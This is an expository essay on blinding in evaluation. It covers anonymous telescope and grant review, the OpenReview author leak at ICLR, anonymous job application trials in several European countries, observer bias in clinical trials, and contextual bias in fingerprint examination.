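In 2018, the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) began hiding applicants' names from the people who allocate observing time on the Hubble telescope. According to STScI's *HST Cycle 26 Anonymous Proposal Reviews*, proposals led by women had succeeded less often than those led by men over the previous 15 rounds. Observers who sat in on the 2017 panels found that more than half of the discussion was about people rather than projects, according to an STScI presentation.

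In the first anonymous round, women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0%, according to *Focus on the Science, Not the Scientist*, a post on the forum MetaFilter. But women had only 12 successes from 138 proposals, and one fewer would have made the rates almost equal. The rounds also differed. Reid, in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*, notes that the first anonymous panel focused on medium and large observing proposals and archive programmes. And the preliminary grades in the last round with names had shown no evidence of gender bias. One round therefore can't show that anonymity closed the gap. The panels' habit of discussing people is a better reason for the change, at least if the aim is to judge the science. STScI has kept the system for every Hubble and Webb telescope review since, and NASA has extended it to other programmes.

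### How authors' identities leak

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, measured this for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from 1,200 old grant applications, and new reviewers scored both versions. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or the research group in 22% of the reviews of redacted applications, guessed wrongly in another 6%, and did not guess in the rest. More than three-quarters of the guesses were therefore right.

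Redaction also reduced how often reviewers correctly identified Black applicants as Black, from 58% of the time to 28%. Most of the drop came from reviewers wrongly assuming that the applicant was White.

Grant applications are especially hard to disguise. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* points out that applicants often work in tiny fields, describe their own preliminary data and cite their own papers. Conference papers seem easier to disguise. Enago, which sells editing services to researchers, describes a study in which 74% to 90% of conference reviews contained no correct guess of who wrote the paper, although experienced reviewers were more likely to guess. At Cosyne, most of the guesses that blind reviewers volunteered were wrong.

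Software can identify a paper's authors better than most reviewers can. In 2003, Hill and Provost showed that a program using only a paper's citations could do so 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Analysing writing style as well would give a program more evidence. Prolific authors, whose reputations are the most important to hide, are therefore the easiest to identify.

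Preprints, which are papers posted online before review, make authors even easier to identify, because a reviewer can search for the title. *Emerging trends in peer review* reports that the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because search engines had made authors so easy to find. But partial blinding can still work. About one in six Cosyne submissions was available online during the review, and Uchida's results were similar when those submissions were excluded. Huber and colleagues add that an anonymous manuscript at least lets reviewers choose not to find out who wrote it.

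When anonymity is optional, a missing name can also become a sign of low prestige. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions, reports that when IOP Publishing encouraged authors at its physics journals to remove their names, more prestigious authors were less likely to do so.

### The OpenReview leak

A fault in the reviewing software can reveal thousands of hidden names. On 27 November 2025 the organisers of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, learned of a bug in OpenReview, its submissions website. The bug let users look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision). OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, about 45% of the conference's total, and circulated them online. One person posted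 comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. ICLR said that outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that the organisers received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers.

The bug had existed for about three weeks, since authors began answering their reviews. The organisers couldn't tell which scores had changed under pressure, so they froze the discussion, restored every review to its state before then, and gave each paper a new area chair. Authors who had honestly persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, and the new area chairs had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. In a later retrospective, ICLR reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years'. The organisers banned community members they found to have colluded or made threats, and rejected their papers.

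Other conferences that used the site suffered less. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews by then, and that the organisers replaced the chairs of nine papers.

Most of the reported harm at ICLR came from exposing the reviewers, who are also anonymous in single-blind review. Their anonymity lets them criticise a paper without fear of retaliation, whereas hiding authors' names is meant to prevent bias.

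### What blinding costs, and the case for track record

Staff took 2 to 8 hours to redact each NIH application, and checking it took another 2 to 4 hours, so the 1,200 applications needed at least 4,800 hours of work. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that the agency could not do this for all its applications. WSDM, Cosyne and Functional Ecology instead asked authors to leave out their own names, which takes far less staff time.

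Blinding can also hide conflicts of interest, since reviewers may not realise that a paper is by a friend or a rival. At WSDM, 59 of the 121 reviewers who could see names had at least one recorded conflict, compared with 47 of the 121 who couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that blinding hid some conflicts. Software that compared email addresses caught some conflicts in both groups. Conferences can also ask authors to list the reviewers who shouldn't see their paper.

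The more serious objection to hiding names is that an author's track record is evidence. Readers can check much of a paper's argument themselves, but a grant reviewer has to predict whether applicants will carry out a plan, and their past projects help with that prediction. NIH instructs its reviewers to consider the investigators and their environment. About 28% of the reviewers who read the redacted applications disagreed that anonymous applications could get a fair, thorough and competent review.

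In the NIH experiment, redaction made White applicants' scores slightly worse and left Black applicants' scores almost unchanged, which halved the gap between them. However, the researchers' preplanned test found no statistically significant difference in how redaction affected the two groups. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have favoured established scientists because of their reputations when names were visible, or that redaction may have removed information reviewers needed. For instance, a leader in some technique might leave out details of the method because reviewers would recognise the name. If missing information was the cause, the effect should fade once applicants learn to write for blind reviewers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not track how well the projects turned out.

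Cosyne provides a better test for papers, because Uchida recorded what happened to each submission over the next five years. Blind scores predicted citations and publication about as well as non-blind scores did. Blind and non-blind reviewers would have chosen papers of similar quality, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than about 5 citations. This is strong evidence that knowing authors' names didn't help reviewers at that conference, for two reasons. Reviewers saw only a two-page summary, so they had more to gain from knowing the author than they would with a full paper. And citations probably favour famous authors regardless of quality, which should have made the non-blind scores look better than they were.

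*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac et al., 2024) compared reviewers' scores for 530 conference submissions with authors' names hidden and with names shown. The two sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well, but they shared only 40% of their top-rated submissions, partly because the scores were so noisy. Adding reviewers might therefore improve decisions more than showing them the names would.

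Showing reviewers the authors' names may still help with aims other than finding the best paper. Uchida estimates that reviewers at Cosyne marked students down largely because they expected students to give less engaging talks, and a conference might reasonably care how engaging its talks are. In Pleskac and colleagues' study, however, author characteristics did not predict the quality of the talks.

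The case for considering track record is stronger for grants, because none of these experiments measured whether reviewers who knew who the applicants were chose better projects. Nakamura and colleagues suggest exploring two-stage review, in which reviewers judge the science before they learn who proposed it. A funder could then score the applicants' record separately, with a weight fixed in advance.

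## Job applications with names removed

A job application usually reveals more about a person than a grant proposal does. European CVs often give age, address, nationality and marital status, and German ones usually include a photograph. Researchers who send employers similar applications under different names have repeatedly found that a foreign-sounding name lowers the chance of being invited to interview. Between 2004 and 2011, public bodies in Sweden, the Netherlands, France and Germany therefore tried anonymous applications, in which recruiters see names and other personal details only after choosing whom to interview.

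### The French trial

In 2006 France passed a law that made anonymous applications compulsory for firms with more than 50 employees, but the government never enforced it. The public employment service, Pôle Emploi, ran a randomised trial in eight of the country's hundred departments in 2009 and 2010 to see how such a rule might work. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* that anonymity hurt the applicants it was supposed to help.

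*Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the procedure. Pôle Emploi invited firms to take part if they had more than 50 employees and had asked it to preselect candidates for a job lasting over three months. Of these firms, 62% accepted. For each job, an agent selected applicants with the required skills. A random draw then decided whether the firm received their CVs unchanged or without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. Firms could still receive other applications directly.

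J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* covers 598 jobs and 1,268 candidates, and defines minority candidates as people who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below other candidates' with ordinary CVs and about 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. While the results were still coming out, The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22 with anonymous CVs, while other candidates' chance rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

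*Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports that anonymity helped women who were competing with men, although in about half of the vacancies all the applicants were of the same sex. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from favouring applicants who resembled them.

### Why minority candidates did worse

Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is self-selection. They found that firms that had refused to take part interviewed and hired fewer minority candidates under the ordinary procedure than participating firms did. The trial had therefore attracted employers who were relatively favourable to minorities, and anonymity prevented them from acting on that inclination.

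The other explanation is that recruiters read a CV differently when they know the applicant's background. According to J-PAL, participating firms gave less weight to career breaks and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority. Suppose a recruiter normally deducts 10 points for a year without work, but only 4 if the applicant lives where jobs are scarce. An applicant from such an area with a one-year break and skills worth 70 points scores 66 if the address is visible and 60 if it is hidden. A rival with 63 points and no career break therefore wins only if the address is hidden.

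This leniency may have been good judgement. In 2009, 15% of immigrants in France were unemployed, compared with 8% of non-immigrants, so a period out of work was probably weaker evidence about an immigrant's ability. But the trial measured interviews and hiring, not job performance, so it can't show whether firms chose better workers with or without names.

The two explanations are compatible. Self-selection explains why the participating firms were unusually favourable to minorities, and leniency about career breaks would be one way they favoured them. The evidence for self-selection is more direct, because the researchers could compare participating firms with those that refused. Minority candidates with career breaks may have had strengths that the researchers didn't record, so the evidence for leniency is weaker.

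The result may not apply to all employers, because firms chose whether to take part. Anonymity might have helped minority candidates at the 38% of firms that refused. But if every firm counts equally, it would have had to narrow the interview gap at those firms by about 17 points to offset the 10.7-point widening at the other 62%. Even non-minority candidates with ordinary CVs had only a 1 in 8 chance of an interview in the trial, so a 17-point gap at the refusing firms is very unlikely unless they interviewed a much larger share of applicants.

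### Gothenburg

The Swedish city of Gothenburg tried anonymous applications from October 2004 to June 2006, mainly to help immigrants get municipal jobs. The personnel offices of two city districts volunteered, but the managers who did the hiring, such as the heads of day-care centres, had no direct say in that decision. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, compared 1,408 applicants for 62 jobs in those districts with 2,121 applicants for 47 jobs in a third district that kept its ordinary procedure.

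Applicants filled in a form about their education and experience and sent it with their usual application. Their instructions were not to reveal their sex, ethnicity, school or university. Personnel staff checked and numbered the forms before passing them to the managers, who received the full applications only after choosing whom to interview.

Åslund and Nordström Skans compared people who had applied for the same job and adjusted for their qualifications. For women, the estimated effect of anonymity is:

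effect = (women's chance − men's chance, anonymous jobs) − (women's chance − men's chance, ordinary jobs)

They did the same for applicants of non-Western and Swedish origin. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Outcome and comparison | Ordinary jobs | Anonymous jobs | Effect of anonymity (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, women against men | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 (3.4) |
| Interview, non-Western against Swedish | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 (4.1) |
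| Job offer, women against men | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 (2.1) |
| Job offer, non-Western against Swedish | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 (2.0) |

Both groups gained interviews, but only women gained job offers. The city did not choose the districts at random. In the comparison district, 48% of residents were foreign-born, against about 15% and 28% in the other two. Its personnel officers also disliked anonymity because they thought it would hinder their own efforts to diversify the staff. The main estimates reweight the comparison jobs to match the mix of occupations in the anonymous ones. Without that step, the interview gain for non-Western applicants falls to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.6, while the gain for women is still 8.0. The evidence that anonymity increased interviews is therefore stronger for women than for non-Western applicants.

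Some identifying information also leaked, as about 11% of the anonymous forms named the applicant's place of education and some applicants telephoned the manager. When Åslund and Nordström Skans excluded applications with identifying information, the estimated interview gains rose to 12.1 points for women and 10.5 for non-Western applicants. The leaks may therefore have weakened the blinding, although these increases are small relative to the standard errors.

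### Whether bias moves to the interview

Blinding ends once the employer has chosen whom to interview. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that blinding may only postpone discrimination to a later stage of hiring. The Gothenburg results seem to fit this, since non-Western applicants gained interviews but not job offers.

But the data are too imprecise to show that this happened. In the anonymous jobs, 29% of applicants were invited to an interview and 7% received an offer, or about one offer for every four invitations. At that rate, if interviewers had treated everyone alike, an 8.4-point increase in interviews would have raised job offers by only about 2 points. The actual estimate is −0.3 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the data are compatible both with fair interviews and with interviews that cancelled the whole gain.

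Women, by contrast, gained more job offers than their extra interviews would predict. Those interviews should also have raised their job offer rate by about 2 percentage points, but the estimated increase is 6.7. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come at the interview, when managers could see the applicants, so blinding is unlikely to have caused that part. The managers in the anonymous districts may have been more willing to hire women, or the women they interviewed may have been stronger in ways the data don't show.

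Krause and colleagues also summarise two trials in the public administration of a Dutch city in 2006 and 2007. Applicants with foreign-sounding names got fewer interviews than other applicants under the ordinary procedure, and anonymity removed that difference. The two groups did not differ in job offers under either procedure. Whether anonymity appears to have helped therefore depends on whether interviews or job offers are measured.

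Krause and colleagues expect discrimination to matter less at the interview, partly because earlier research found it strongest when employers choose whom to invite, and partly because meeting people may weaken stereotypes. If they are right, helping more applicants reach the interview is valuable even though the interviewer can see them. The remaining bias will also depend on how the employer runs the interview.

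### The German pilot

Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency began a year-long pilot in November 2010. Eight organisations volunteered, including Deutsche Post, L'Oréal and Procter & Gamble, and filled 246 jobs from 8,550 anonymous applications, according to SBS's *Anonymous job applications tested in Germany*. Applicants said how long they had held each job but not the dates. Leaving out the dates made it harder to guess applicants' ages, and would also have hidden the career breaks that seem to have counted against anonymous minority candidates in France.

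The pilot's detailed results are much less clear than a status report that, according to SBS, credited the procedure with demonstrably improving women's and immigrants' chances of an interview. Assignment was not random, so Krause and colleagues compared anonymous recruitment with earlier rounds or similar jobs, which they could do for seven of nine hiring processes.

In one application process, the estimated effect of removing names depended on the comparison group. The organisation reviewed 809 applications anonymously, from people with an average age of 20. Compared with similar applicants the year before, those with a migration background were about 30 percentage points more likely to get an interview, while women's chances had not clearly changed. The organisation had also reviewed 129 applications with names visible earlier the same year, before the anonymous procedure began. Compared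 with that group, women were about 14 percentage points less likely to get an interview under anonymous review, and the chances of applicants with a migration background had not clearly changed. Only about 3% of the 809 applicants, or roughly 24 people, had a migration background.

Krause and colleagues suggest that anonymity ended discrimination against women in two other hiring processes. In one of them, women's chance of an interview was 9 percentage points higher with anonymous applications, but the chance for men without a migration background was almost 15 points higher. These results are not evidence that women had been at a disadvantage in that process.

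The pilot's most consistent finding was that, with anonymous applications, sex and migration background made little difference to who got an interview in most of the hiring processes. This suggests that the redaction worked, but not that there had been discrimination to remove. The pilot also had too little data to study job offers.

Participation bias was probably large here too. Most of the organisations already had measures to promote disadvantaged groups. An earlier German study found more discrimination in small and medium-sized firms, but only one medium-sized firm joined the pilot. Krause and colleagues think anonymity would have a larger effect in a representative sample of firms, which is plausible but untested.

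### When employers already favour under-represented groups

Krause and colleagues describe a similar result to that of the French firms, from a small randomised trial at a European economics institute. Under the ordinary procedure, women were more likely than men to be invited to interview for postdoctoral jobs. The difference disappeared when the institute hid applicants' identities.

Krause and colleagues also suggest that anonymity ended favourable treatment of migrants in one process of the German pilot. The evidence is weak, because men without a migration background also had lower chances of an interview when applications were anonymous. Their chances were lower by about as much as migrants' in one comparison and by more in the other.

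As with orchestra screens, hiding a candidate's sex or ethnicity is a loss only if the employer wants it to count. Swedish law let employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates were equally qualified, but did not allow the same for ethnicity. An employer with this policy could still apply it after the interviews, but only to the candidates it had interviewed.

Åslund and Nordström Skans point out that an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career will probably look less impressive if an anonymous form hides both. But including them would often reveal that the applicant is foreign.

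### Costs, and whether to make it compulsory

The German organisations tried four methods of hiding information. They most often blacked out details on the original documents, which was slow and prone to error. One organisation copied the permitted details into a new document. Others switched off fields in their online application forms or gave applicants a standard form. The standard form worked best because it took little effort once designed and made applicants easier to compare. Gothenburg first let its districts choose their own methods, but also moved to a standard form after finding that converting applications by hand took staff too long.

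A standard form puts more of the work on applicants. In Gothenburg, jobs with anonymous applications attracted about 23 applicants each, compared with 45 for ordinary jobs, and Åslund and Nordström Skans suggest that the extra effort may have put some people off. In Germany, 48% of surveyed applicants who had used a standard form preferred anonymous applications and 31% preferred ordinary ones. *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) found that potential applicants liked anonymised résumés best, then standard forms, then traditional résumés. The method that takes employers the least work may therefore not be the one applicants like most.

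Of the managers who had used the anonymous procedure in Gothenburg, 60% viewed it negatively and 24% positively, and administrators complained about the extra work. German recruiters were more positive, especially about removing photographs, but their organisations had volunteered to take part.

Krause and colleagues oppose a compulsory national scheme. They argue that anonymity is pointless where almost every applicant gets an interview, as in one German process that invited 93% of them, and unrealistic for jobs such as chief executive. They think firms should adopt it voluntarily, because discrimination makes employers miss good workers. The French trial is evidence against relying on voluntary adoption, since the firms that refused to take part interviewed and hired fewer minority candidates.

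The Gothenburg trial is the closest of these cases to a compulsory scheme, because the managers had not chosen to take part, and the interview gap for minorities closed. In the French trial, where firms volunteered, the gap widened. This contrast is what one would expect if volunteers are the least biased employers, but the two trials also differed in many other ways, including their forms, their jobs and how they chose a comparison group.

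A law also needs enforcement, but the French law of 2006 had no penalties and didn't specify in detail whom it covered. Krause and colleagues describe an American proposal that would instead reward firms for hiring anonymously, for example with lower liability insurance premiums. That might attract more employers than an unpaid pilot, but those who most wanted to see applicants' names could still decline to take part.

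## Blinded assessors in clinical trials and forensic laboratories

The hiring trials compared different applicants under different procedures. Some clinical trials allow a more direct test of blinding, because two assessors judge the same patients and only one knows who received which treatment. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get the comparison treatment, or control. An assessor then judges how each patient is doing. Recording a death takes little judgement, but an assessor who hopes that a treatment works may see a nearly closed wound as healed.

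### The same patients, assessed twice

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which both kinds of assessor had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They found 21 with usable results, covering 4,391 patients. For each trial they calculated:

- odds ratio = odds of failure with the new treatment ÷ odds of failure with the control
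- ratio of odds ratios = unblinded assessors' odds ratio ÷ blinded assessors' odds ratio

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the assessors disagree about ten of the treated patients:

| Assessor | Failures, new treatment | Failures, control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (40/60) ÷ (50/50) = 0.67 |
| Unblinded | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43 |

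The ratio of odds ratios is 0.43 ÷ 0.67, or 0.64. A ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessor. The average across the 21 real trials was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe this as exaggerating the odds ratio by 36%. In the example, an exaggeration of this size makes the treatment seem to prevent 20 failures per 100 patients instead of 10.

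Disagreement over very few patients can produce a bias of this size. In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between the two assessors' results. A treatment's effect depends on the difference between the number of failures in each group, which is usually small compared with the number of patients.

Unblinded assessors rated both groups more favorably than blinded assessors did, especially the treated patients. In the treatment groups, they counted 421 failures where blinded assessors counted 649, or 35% fewer. In the control groups, they counted 563 where blinded assessors counted 686, or 18% fewer.

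A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the benefit by 68%, although the confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

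Good agreement between assessors did not prevent the bias, so training assessors until they agree does not replace blinding them. In the first review, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. In the second review, the trial with the largest bias compared two wrinkle fillers using a scale with a reported inter-rater agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

The size and direction of the bias varied widely. In one trial of treatments for an eye infection, unblinded assessors strongly favoured the control, an intravenous form of the drug, over the new oral form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors may also overcorrect for the bias they expect in themselves, as Wilson and Brekke found people do with other biases. Hróbjartsson's team therefore advises against using the average bias to correct the results of an individual trial.

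The blinded and unblinded assessors often differed in more than whether they knew the treatment. In the wrinkle trial, blinded investigators rated photographs, while the unblinded assessor had given the treatment and saw the patient in person. The average exaggeration was 0.30 standard deviations in the ten scale trials where the two assessors used different procedures, and 0.09 in the six where they used the same procedure. The 0.09 could be due to chance and, with so few trials, so could the difference between the two averages. The one trial free of all the confounders the researchers had listed showed a bias of 0.22, close to the overall average but imprecise. The reviews are good evidence that unblinded assessment, as practised in trials, tends to exaggerate the benefits of new treatments. They are weaker evidence of how much of this comes from knowing the treatment and how much from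 examining the patient in a different way or having given the treatment.

### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so researchers more often compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did this in the MetaBLIND study, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They used 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments. They compared trials only within the same meta-analysis, to keep the treatments and outcomes roughly alike.

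Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear average effect of blinding. In the 397 trials used to study assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. For the most subjective outcomes, such as scores on a depression scale, the ratio was 1.10, which is in the opposite direction from the expected bias but very imprecise. They also found no clear evidence that blinding patients or healthcare staff mattered. They wrote that the result surprised them.

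The same split had appeared before. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined four earlier comparisons between trials and also produced an estimate of 1.01. Those studies had mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, which could have hidden a bias, but MetaBLIND analysed subjective outcomes separately and still found none.

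The two designs' results conflict less than their averages suggest. The intervals from the 2012 review and MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both.

Comparing blinded with unblinded trials can also miss a bias, because the trials may differ in other ways. Suppose a drug's true odds ratio is 0.64 in tightly controlled trials, where patients take every dose, and 0.80 in looser trials, where many patients skip doses. Only the tightly controlled trials blind their assessors, and the unblinded assessors exaggerate the drug's benefit, so the looser trials report 0.64 instead of 0.80. The ratio of the two reported odds ratios is then 1.00, even though every unblinded trial is biased by 20%.

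Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility but think such differences would more often make blinding look more important than it is. Trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to hide the next patient's treatment assignment from the staff enrolling patients, and failing to hide it can itself exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Adjusting for that and for several other differences, one at a time, hardly changed the results. However, researchers may misclassify which trials were blinded, and assessors may discover the treatment during a trial, and either problem would hide a bias. MetaBLIND also had to leave out topics where every trial was blinded, which may be the ones where blinding matters most.

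Comparisons within a trial avoid most of these problems because the patients are the same, but they come from an unusual set of trials. In the 2012 review, 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, whereas more than half of the MetaBLIND meta-analyses on assessors concerned drugs. An unblinded assessor may also behave differently when a blinded colleague is rating the same patients. The bias does not appear everywhere. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes five earlier studies that compared local investigators with central reviewers. The two studies of how long patients lived without their cancer progressing found no apparent difference. Of the three studies of tumour shrinkage, one found that local investigators overestimated the response by 17.5%, and the other two found no evidence of overestimation.

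*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review of both designs, concludes that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from comparisons between trials. That ranking seems right, because comparisons within trials better show whether unblinded assessors judge patients differently. However, MetaBLIND gives reason to doubt that the average unblinded trial is as biased as the 36% suggests.

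Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible, and blinding the assessor is usually easier than blinding the patient or the surgeon. The EQUATOR Network's *20a. Who was blinded*, a guide to reporting trials, suggests photographing skin lesions before and after treatment for an outside observer to assess. X-rays sometimes have to be altered before they are assessed because they can reveal the treatment, for example by showing the ceramic in a new implant. Researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons could rate them without seeing which implant the patient had. The alterations did not make the ratings less reliable or harder to make.

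Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider the cost of blinding assessors minor compared with the cost of running a trial. Yet they cite a study in which 90% of orthopaedic trauma trials had unblinded assessors. Blinding also can't stop researchers from reporting only the outcomes that favour a treatment, which is why researchers register a trial's outcomes in advance.

### Fingerprint examiners and misleading information

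An assessor in a clinical trial can judge a wound without knowing the treatment, but a forensic examiner can be blinded only to information the examination doesn't require. Fingerprint examiners, for example, need to see both the latent print, which is a mark left at a crime scene and often smudged or partial, and the clear print from a known person, but they don't need to know that the suspect has confessed.

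In 2004 the psychologist Itiel Dror proposed testing whether such information affects examiners. David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain it would not and told Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. Dror and Charlton went ahead and published two small experiments.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. They didn't reveal this, and presented the pair as a notorious false match that had led to the arrest of an innocent man. The Psychologist reports that only one expert still called the pair a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

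The false information in this experiment was extreme. If true, it would have been excellent evidence that the prints came from different people, so being swayed by it was not foolish. But an examiner's job is to report what the prints show, and these were the same prints as before.

In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) used subtler information and more prints. Six experts each compared eight latent prints with known prints, again without knowing that they had judged the same prints before. According to an account on the website of the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the experts received false information about four of the eight that contradicted their earlier conclusions, suggesting either that the print was the criminal's or that police had eliminated the person. Four of the six experts changed at least one decision, for a total of six changes across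 the 48 comparisons.

Six changes in 48 comparisons is 12.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 25%. Examiners may also change their minds about a difficult print without any new information, so context may not explain every change. The experiments show that experienced examiners can contradict themselves about the same prints, but not how often context causes errors in ordinary casework.

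Later research makes it unlikely that the effect was a fluke. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

### The Mayfield misidentification

The false match in Dror and colleagues' story was real. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its fingerprint database for a print from a bag of detonators found near the scene. It wrongly matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent 14 days in custody. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised after Spanish police traced the print to Ouhnane Daoud.

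*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the two men's prints were similar but that the examiners had overlooked "important differences", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006).

The database search had made a misleading resemblance more likely. Suppose one person in ten million has a print similar enough to fool an examiner. A suspect whom police found in some other way will almost never be one of those people, but a search of 40 million people's records will turn up about four of them. The Inspector General's report, as quoted by Forensic Resources, describes this "elevated danger of encountering a close non-match".

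The investigation also blamed circular reasoning. An examiner who has seen the suspect's clear print may see its features in a smudged latent print, and then count those features as evidence of a match. Hiding the case file would not have prevented this, because the bias came from the suspect's print, which the examiner needed.

### Recording a judgement before seeing more

Linear sequential unmasking deals with this problem by controlling the order in which examiners see things. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

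1. The examiner studies the latent print alone, without the suspect's print or the case file.
2. The examiner records the features that are visible, what they support, and how confident the judgement is.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and logs every change.

Suppose an examiner marks twelve features in a smudged print, sure of eight and unsure of four. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner withdraws one of the uncertain features and adds three new ones. An ordinary report would list fourteen features. The log also shows which three were added after the examiner saw the suspect's print, so a second examiner or a defence lawyer knows which ones to question.

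This combines temporary blinding with a form of precommitment in which the examiner commits to a first reading of the evidence rather than to criteria. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* also describes a safeguard called the evidence line-up, in which examiners compare the trace with samples from several people without knowing which is the suspect's. A match with one of the other people's samples is plainly an error.

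The original procedure was for comparing a trace with a reference sample. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version for other forensic decisions, including the examination of crime scenes. Experts still start with the evidence and see only information that is relevant to their task. The order of the rest depends on how strongly each item could bias the expert and how objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a forensic pathologist, who should examine the body before learning anything else about the case. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror applies the same idea to detectives, who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony.

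The three criteria can conflict, since a suspect's fingerprint is both highly relevant and highly biasing. Someone other than the examiner therefore has to see the information first and decide the order in which the examiner sees it.

Software output can also bias a comparison. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches from a simulated search. They judged a face to be more similar to the criminal's when told that the software had given it a high score, although the scores were assigned at random. A laboratory could hide such scores until the examiner has recorded a comparison.

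### Whether examiners need the context

Some experts object that context improves their work. Pathologists in drug-safety research have made a similar case against reading slides blind, and one article contrasts "the uninformed versus the informed pathologist". The objection is partly right. A fingerprint examiner who knows that a print came from a curved bottle can allow for the distortion. Sequential unmasking lets the examiner have this information because it is relevant to interpreting the print.

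A confession, by contrast, may be good evidence that the suspect left the print, but the court will hear about it separately. Suppose the confession should multiply the odds that the suspect left the print by 10, the resemblance between the prints should multiply them by 20, and the two are independent. Together they should multiply the odds by 200. If the examiner takes the confession into account, the report may present the fingerprint evidence alone as multiplying the odds by 200. A court that then counts the confession again will multiply them by 2,000. Knowing about the confession may make the examiner's conclusion more accurate, but it makes the court's less accurate. The same double counting occurs when a teacher grades an essay knowing the student's test score.

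The practical objections are stronger, especially at crime scenes. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says that it remains unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure there. Somebody has usually labelled the incident as a type of crime before investigators arrive. Dutch forensic team leaders acknowledge that the label makes it hard to keep an open mind, but rely on investigators' objectivity to limit the bias. The evidence on fingerprint examiners gives little reason for that confidence. Where the label can't be withheld, investigators can at least record what they knew and when, as the review recommends.

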